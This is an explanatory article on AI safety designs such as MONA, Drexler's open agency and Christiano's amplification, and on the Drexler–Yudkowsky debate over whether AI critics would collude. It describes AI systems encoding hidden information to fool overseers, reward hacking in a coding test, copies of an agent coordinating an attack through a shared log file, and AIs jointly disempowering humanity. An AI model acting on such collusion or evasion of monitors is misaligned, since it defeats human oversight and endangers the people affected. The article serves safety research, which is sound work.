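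A system may also have acquired unwanted goals elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a particular "character" might cheat even if MONA doesn't reward cheating. MONA can remove one reason for a harmful plan without ruling out others.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concludes that Karnofsky's version of step scoring, now sometimes called MONA, also depends on confining the AI while it is thinking, because the AI could otherwise do damage before submitting a step for approval. Byrnes also says the method isn't meant to be a complete solution to safety.

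### Ability the overseer doesn't have

A system that must satisfy an overseer may miss excellent ideas that nobody understands. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that at first looked like a mistake. Experts recognised its brilliance only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn this move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen how it helped. Like a quantilizer, MONA gives up some very good plans to avoid very bad ones.

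MONA can still do better than the people who guide it. Suppose the approval score is the reward that a human expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a system maximising this score perfectly will earn at least as much measured reward as the expert from every starting point. It can earn more because it compares all the available actions, including good ones the expert may overlook. A chess player can judge positions well and still miss a strong move, so a program that checks every move with that player's judgement could beat them.

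The guarantee is only as useful as the expert's forecasts. Byrnes said he had never heard of a manager and an employee working together the way step scoring requires. Managers usually learn from results, and may promote someone whose methods they didn't understand at first. Under MONA, steps can't earn reward directly from the success they lead to, although an overseer could still learn from experience before judging a new task.

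Overseers could get help with their forecasts by asking a research team or setting up a prediction market, where people bet on how useful an action will be. But the helpers might recognise a cheat and correctly predict that it will earn a high reward. In the loan example, traders could notice the coded nationality and bet that the summary will lead to a correct decision, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward discrimination.

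Bensinger's lottery selects plans that work, so a harmful step survives if it makes success more likely. MONA instead selects steps that overseers approve of, so a harmful step survives if it looks useful or harmless to them. This helps when the dangerous plans contain steps that overseers can't justify, but not when every step has a convincing reason and the whole plan is still disastrous. MONA also doesn't ensure that any approved plan will achieve a hard goal, particularly when experts can't tell which early steps are useful.

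### Whether limited systems can compete

Gwern argues that people will replace tools with agents because agents are faster and learn better. If a person takes half the time in a trading decision, even a perfect program can at most double the speed of the decision while that person stays involved. Competitors who remove the person can go much faster. People may also become less useful for checking a program's work. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch their blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the program suggested. As the programs improved, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking the wrong move.

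This argument is weaker when decisions can wait. Drexler expects leaders to keep control of strategy because it unfolds slowly and they don't want to give up power. If a project takes 100 weeks and people spend 10 of them reviewing its plans, removing the reviews saves only a tenth of the time. But if AI cuts the other 90 weeks to 10, the reviews take up half the project, and the pressure to remove them grows.

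Gwern also argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This shows that an agent can score at least as high as a tool, but more freedom to raise a score is an advantage only while the score measures what people want. In the coding test, ordinary training achieved a higher measured score than MONA but produced worse programs.

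Some of the abilities Gwern calls agent-like require little freedom to act on the world. One is a neural network's ability to choose which parts of its input to spend computation on, which a translation service can do while only translating. Others, such as choosing which experiment to run next, could take a system further outside its limits. One critic of Gwern's view argued that agents would be useful, but that most of an AI's intelligence would still come from training large models to predict fixed data. If so, developers might add only a small component that acts, and strictly limit it.

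Even a system that starts with clear limits may gradually lose them. Ought warns that developers can nearly always improve a chosen measure by training all the parts together on the final result. The parts then stop having separate jobs that people can understand, so developers can lose the ability to check why the system works in exchange for a slightly better score.

Developers already use outcome scoring to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A program can check a final number or run code much more easily than a person can judge every line of working. Outcome scoring doesn't necessarily conflict with MONA, whose steps end only when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment. A model that thinks for an hour and gives one answer has taken a single step. The two conflict when a model acts, sees what happened and acts again, and training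 rewards the whole sequence for its final result.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do too little harm to justify making them less capable. They recommended better monitoring first. But they warned against rewarding a system for satisfying a weak monitor while training it on final outcomes. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

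## Dividing the planning among several systems and people

A service with a narrow job can do only part of a decisive plan, so someone has to choose the parts and fit them together. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing that work too. In his proposal, some AI systems suggest plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited pieces. People set the goal and make the main decisions. He calls this an *open agency* and contrasts it with a single agent that plans and acts out of sight.

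Large organisations already work in much the same way. A hospital that wants a new wing may ask several architects for designs, pay surveyors to find faults in them, and hire contractors to build it within a set budget and deadline. Drexler thinks this approach suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long period. He has no objection to a single agent that plays a board game or drives a car.

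Drexler divides the planning into roles but doesn't limit how capable each system can be. He notes that a large and very capable AI model could fill any or all of the roles. He expects the relations between the systems to catch much of what each one gets wrong.

### Planning an emulation in stages

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler names four stages: proposing plans, choosing one, executing it and overseeing the work. A team that wanted fast whole-brain emulation might go through them as follows.

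The team writes a prompt with the goal, the budget and some rough ideas, and gives it to five different AI models. The models return 500 outline plans. One starts with decades of brain scanning, and another with taking over every large data centre on Earth. Nothing has happened in the world yet, and the team will discard nearly all of these plans.

Other AI systems then compete to find problems. One looks for dangers to the volunteers, another examines who would control the finished emulations, and another recalculates the cost of the chips. The team reads the best plans alongside the criticisms and picks one. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The plan has to be readable anyway, because other systems must follow it.

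Next, the team divides the plan into a series of jobs. One service gets six months and a fixed sum to scan a mouse brain, and another gets a year to design a chip. Neither is assigned to produce an emulation. Monitoring systems compare the spending and results with the plan, check that the work is legal, and report to the team. If the mouse scans are too blurred, the team takes the new data back to the proposing systems. Drexler argues that sensible plans always include ways to revise them, so he doesn't regard correcting an open agency as a special problem.

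The data-centre takeover now has to get past the critics, the team and the monitors. The critics might also notice a harm that nobody asked about, such as the possible bomb in Wentworth's fusion design. But if the team wants emulations in order to dominate everyone else, each stage can work perfectly and help the team do so. Looking back in 2023 on his 2019 report, Drexler expected irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people to be the main threat.

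Dividing the planning can also hide harm. Suppose 40 services each rent 2% of a country's data-centre capacity for one project. Each reviewer sees one modest contract, but the project ends up with 80% of the capacity. A monitor would detect this if it added up the contracts, but not if it only compared each contract with its own budget.

### How small choices multiply

Splitting a search into stages doesn't necessarily weaken it. Let *p(a)* be the probability of plan *a* in the source. If the first stage keeps the best fraction *q*₁, each surviving plan becomes 1/*q*₁ times as likely as before, as it does with a quantilizer. The next stage keeps the best fraction *q*₂ of what reaches it, which makes each survivor another 1/*q*₂ times as likely. A plan that survives all *k* stages therefore has probability

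p(a) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k)

If each stage *i* keeps a fraction *q*ᵢ of its options, the total strength of selection is the product of all the 1/*q*ᵢ. Ten stages that each keep one option in ten can select as strongly as a single choice among ten billion.

The same rule applies to a team that builds its plan piece by piece. Ten decisions with ten options each allow ten billion plans. The team ends up with one of them, though it never compares more than ten options at a time.

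The product of the number of options at each stage limits how strongly the stages together can favour any one quality. Suppose ten stages each choose from ten options, and each option adds a fixed number of points to a plan's score, regardless of the other choices. Picking the best option at every stage then gives the best of all ten billion plans. If the options affect one another, the team may miss the best plan, because the cheapest scanner might need the most expensive chip. Stages that look for different qualities also partly work against one another.

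Dividing the planning among several systems and people can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and a different system or person chooses among ten options at each. Disaster happens only if the one dangerous option is chosen at every stage. If all ten planners chose at random, that would happen on average once in ten billion tries. If all ten prefer the dangerous option because it makes success more likely, disaster is certain. If nine prefer it and the tenth chooses at random, the chance is one in ten. If the tenth always rejects it, the disaster never happens.

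### What division can change

The effect of dividing a search depends on what each stage scores. If every stage scores options by how likely they are to make the project succeed, the stages together are one strong search for success, and Bensinger's argument applies to it. Critics help because they score options on something else. They lose this advantage if their developers train them on whether the project eventually succeeded, since they would then learn to approve whatever works.

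It also matters whether the critics make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a hard goal, the odds that a successful plan was disastrous were 100 to 1. Suppose three critics review the successful plans, and each approves every safe plan and one in ten disastrous plans.

| How the critics' mistakes are related | Disastrous plans that pass all three | Odds that an approved plan is disastrous |
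|---|---|---|
| Each makes mistakes independently | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Half of each critic's mistakes are shared by all | About 1 in 20 | About 5 to 1 |
| All make exactly the same mistakes | 1 in 10 | 10 to 1 |

A fourth independent critic would improve the odds in the top row to 1 to 100. In the middle row, even a thousand more critics with the same blind spot would leave the odds at about 5 to 1.

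AI models are likely to share some blind spots because their developers train them on much of the same text. Giving one language model several different prompts may be the easiest way to set up an open agency, but it is also likely to produce the most similar critics. Drexler thinks developers can make models differ through training and prompting. A team could measure how much this reduces the mistakes they share by planting known flaws in plans and counting how often all the critics miss the same flaw.

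Dividing the planning also lets people review the work between stages. A team that reviews ten options at each of ten stages reads 100 options, which is far more practical than reading the ten billion complete plans those options could form. The team can also stop the project at any stage. These reviews help only when the team can tell from the options what is wrong with them.

Text passed between systems can also carry hidden information, as the loan summaries did in Farquhar and colleagues' test. Someone would have to check the plans that Drexler's systems pass to one another for messages that only those systems can decode.

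### Whether the systems would collude

Besides making the same mistakes as the systems they are supposed to criticise, AI critics might collude with those systems to deceive people. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can easily prevent such collusion, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the argument. He says that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

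Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect if one refuses | The others can go ahead | The deception fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Single, with little visible |
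| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

He thinks developers already have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. For example, several competing systems give better answers than one, and a fixed model that treats each job separately gives more consistent results. If 20 critics each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a deception, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If the critics are copies that all behave the same way, the chance remains 10%.

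Yudkowsky replied that twenty entities much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if that left them all better off. They could make agreements by predicting one another's reasoning, which people couldn't predict well enough to join in. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting to set up circumstances that would make them betray one another.

Giving the systems different goals may not stop them from cooperating against people. Suppose two AIs want to do different things with the world, and each values controlling it at 1, being shut down at 0, and the other AI's control at 0. If they disempower humanity together and toss a coin for control, each expects a value of 0.5, so both prefer this to being shut down. If each valued the other's control at −1, the coin toss would be worth 0 and neither would prefer it to a shutdown. Yudkowsky thought that building two AIs with exactly opposite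 goals would take far more skill than developers have. Another participant in the discussion answered that an AI could just as well ally with people against the other AI, particularly if developers had partly succeeded in giving it human values.

The coin-toss argument assumes that each system has goals for the future of the world. Drexler doubts that language models trained to predict text have such goals by nature, and he wants systems that answer one question and keep no memory of it. But he wrote in 2023 that language models can readily play the part of a power-seeking agent. The systems would therefore need to be kept from playing that part as well as from communicating with one another.

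The two men were also defending different claims. Drexler said that some arrangements of superintelligent systems would avoid collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails wouldn't refute him. Yudkowsky agreed that such arrangements must exist somewhere among all possible minds, but he doubted that developers could find one with present methods in the time available. A commenter sympathetic to Drexler similarly complained that people choosing a research approach need to know which designs are likely to work. The commenter thought that copies of a model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it.

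Someone who appears to be Drexler replied that a team should often treat copies of a system as a single source of information. They also suggested saving a system's state and rerunning it from that point with different inputs. A deceptive system would then have to keep its deception consistent across many trials without remembering any of them.

Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thinks only about molecular machines and knows as little as possible about minds. He thought people would be safer that way, though still probably doomed. An alarm would alert the AI's makers if it started thinking about people or other AIs, and they would then stop the whole line of research. AIs that look for one another's lies have to understand deception, and he didn't want to build systems that understand it. His objection applies most strongly to critics that look for dishonesty. It applies less to a critic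 that checks whether a bridge will carry its load, because that critic needs to know about steel, not deception.

Another commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of systems but sided with Yudkowsky about two AIs that debate each other freely. The commenter favoured methods in which an AI can affect only how fast an answer arrives. For example, an AI could suggest where a program should look for a proof, while a fixed procedure checks every step. A bad suggestion would waste time but couldn't make a false proof pass. This gives the AI very little opportunity to collude, but it works only for problems whose answers a fixed procedure can check.

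### Checking that the systems are separate

Drexler's argument relies on restricted communication, and a restriction can fail without anyone noticing. In AISI's test on the real internet, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one run could affect another.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and believes they are isolated, but all of them can read and write the same forgotten log file. They could use the file to share what they learn and plan an attack on another company's computers. If the attack needs 500 agents and 600 join it, the other 400 can't prevent it just by refusing.

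A large number of agents gives little protection here, because they are alike, they can communicate, and the attack doesn't need them all. An open agency with different proposers, critics and monitors should be harder to turn against its owners, but it would lose much of that advantage if its members also shared a channel that nobody knew about.

A team that relied on independent critics would therefore have to test their independence, for instance by giving one system a harmless piece of information and checking whether it turns up in another's work. The team would have to repeat the test as the systems became more capable.

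### Soares's dilemma

Soares argued in 2022 that dividing AI into services avoids the hard part of alignment without solving it. He expected that either the services would be too limited to capture what makes intelligence powerful, and so couldn't do the work, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem by itself. He saw Drexler's approach as a plan for people and narrow services to perform the pivotal act together, and he didn't expect it to succeed.

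Drexler replied that his argument about collusion doesn't assume limited intelligence. He accepts that a single system may be extremely capable and hard to trust, and relies on other systems to contain the danger. Soares's dilemma is therefore decisive only if a capable system can defeat that arrangement. Avoiding a problem can also be a good way to deal with it, as when a town protects its schoolchildren by moving the school off a flood plain.

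Dividing the planning must still produce something powerful enough to make a difference. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. The reply, again apparently Drexler's, was that systems with limited tasks could help design and build defences, while teams of AIs attacked the designs to find their weaknesses. The defenders would act first, gather vast physical resources, and restrict what later adversaries could get.

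A plan to make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve is itself decisive, and it openly includes gathering resources and removing threats. Dividing the planning gives more people and systems a chance to check whose resources the defenders will take and whom they will treat as adversaries, but it doesn't make those steps harmless. Drexler acknowledges that such a plan may require more human coordination than people can easily manage.

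Other researchers have taken up the idea of an open agency. davidad drafted a design for one in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In March 2024, he added that *Safeguarded AI*, his programme thesis for the research agency ARIA, had largely replaced the draft, though he still considered the newer design an open agency architecture.

### Combining the services

Ngo discussed the 2019 report with Drexler several times and wrote up his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into a system that could compete with a single agent.

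Some tasks are also hard to split. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing his comments, and that impression kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. People could let the services work out their own division of labour during training, but then nobody might understand what each part does. Ngo pointed out that one could call each lobe of the human brain a service on that basis, but this wouldn't show that humans are safe.

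Drexler also expected developers to merge services that need similar abilities, and the success of general language models fits this prediction. In 2023 he conceded that, judging by these models, general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of systems.

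Ngo was most worried about the service that combines the others. To manage a long project, it would need to know a lot about the world and follow its plans over long periods. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into limited services too, and that the two of them would then disagree about whether the divided version could compete. Ngo thought that superintelligence made of services was significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with unlimited goals, but he objected mainly that such an arrangement might not last.

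### Helping a person think for longer

Christiano proposed another way to build a large piece of thinking from smaller ones. A person breaks a question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to reproduce what the whole group could do, and repeat the process. He hoped this would produce the result a person would reach with much more time to think.

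A comment under Arnold's dialogue recalled a 2017 Facebook exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Christiano. According to the comment, Christiano recognised that searching for powerful plans is difficult, but thought machine learning could help a person think for longer without going through the dangerous part of that search. The commenter countered that any system that helps someone think about an important problem must already be able to find helpful plans.

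Yudkowsky gave what he called an oversimplified account of his disagreement with Christiano, in which Christiano treats learning a function from examples as a basic operation that machine learning can supply. On this view, a person who asks an assistant to copy her reasoning would get a copy of it. Yudkowsky suspected that the copy would also contain strange extra behaviour. Small differences could matter a great deal when a plan depends on many answers. If there are 1,000 answers and each has an independent 99.9% chance of matching what the person would have said, the chance that all of them match is about 37%. Checking can repair many of these errors, but only if the checkers don't share them.

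In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no concrete version of the proposal in which all the parts worked at once. He called the difficulties severe but warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, though not with Yudkowsky's description of his beliefs.

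Christiano's method differs from an open agency in that the assistants can all be copies of the same model, and nobody has to set them against one another. One participant in the collusion discussion thought that different prompts could make copies behave very differently. The copies could then play different roles, but they might still share the same blind spots.

### The person who puts the tasks together

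Someone who hands out a long series of limited tasks may be doing the dangerous search themselves. A project leader could ask one service for ten scanning methods, choose the most promising, ask another for ten ways to obtain the equipment, and continue until she had a decisive plan. She wouldn't need to tell any of them her final goal. Each service would stay within its budget and deadline, but those limits wouldn't apply to her own search.

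If she makes real choices, her conscience and her fear of prison can keep some harmful steps out of the plan, as they do in other human projects. But she may be doing less of the choosing than it appears. Suppose that at every stage the services narrow 10,000 options to ten, and she picks one. The services have cut the options by a factor of 1,000, which is about 10 bits of selection, and her pick adds about 3.3 bits. She therefore does only a quarter of the selecting, even though she makes every final decision. If she always picks the option at the top of the list, the services do all the selecting.

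Ngo expected pressure in that direction. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep one. It may then join its AI systems together and give them an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than others.

The systems might also take over deciding which tasks come next. Bullock approvingly quoted a remark, apparently by Drexler, that it would be even better if the models could propose the division of work themselves. This would help when a project is too complicated for a person to organise. It would also bring back the overseer that worried Ngo, unless people or independent systems reviewed the proposed division as carefully as they reviewed the plan.

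The plan-space argument applies to any process that selects strongly for plans that succeed, and a group can do that even if no member understands the whole plan. Drexler argued in 2019 that a group of competing systems needn't behave like one rational agent. Companies competing for the same customers, for example, don't act on a single set of preferences. But the plan-space argument can still apply to such a group, because it doesn't require a rational agent.

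A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* warned that a group can also drift towards results that none of its members want, even if every member is well-intentioned, citing examples such as harmful corporations made up of good people. Drexler had said that planning models take their goals from prompts, so people can easily change those goals. The commenter replied that the goals of a whole organisation can be notoriously hard to change, and that people need to study particular designs before assuming otherwise. Such a study could start by running a harmless project, changing its goal halfway through, and measuring how long the systems keep working towards the old one.
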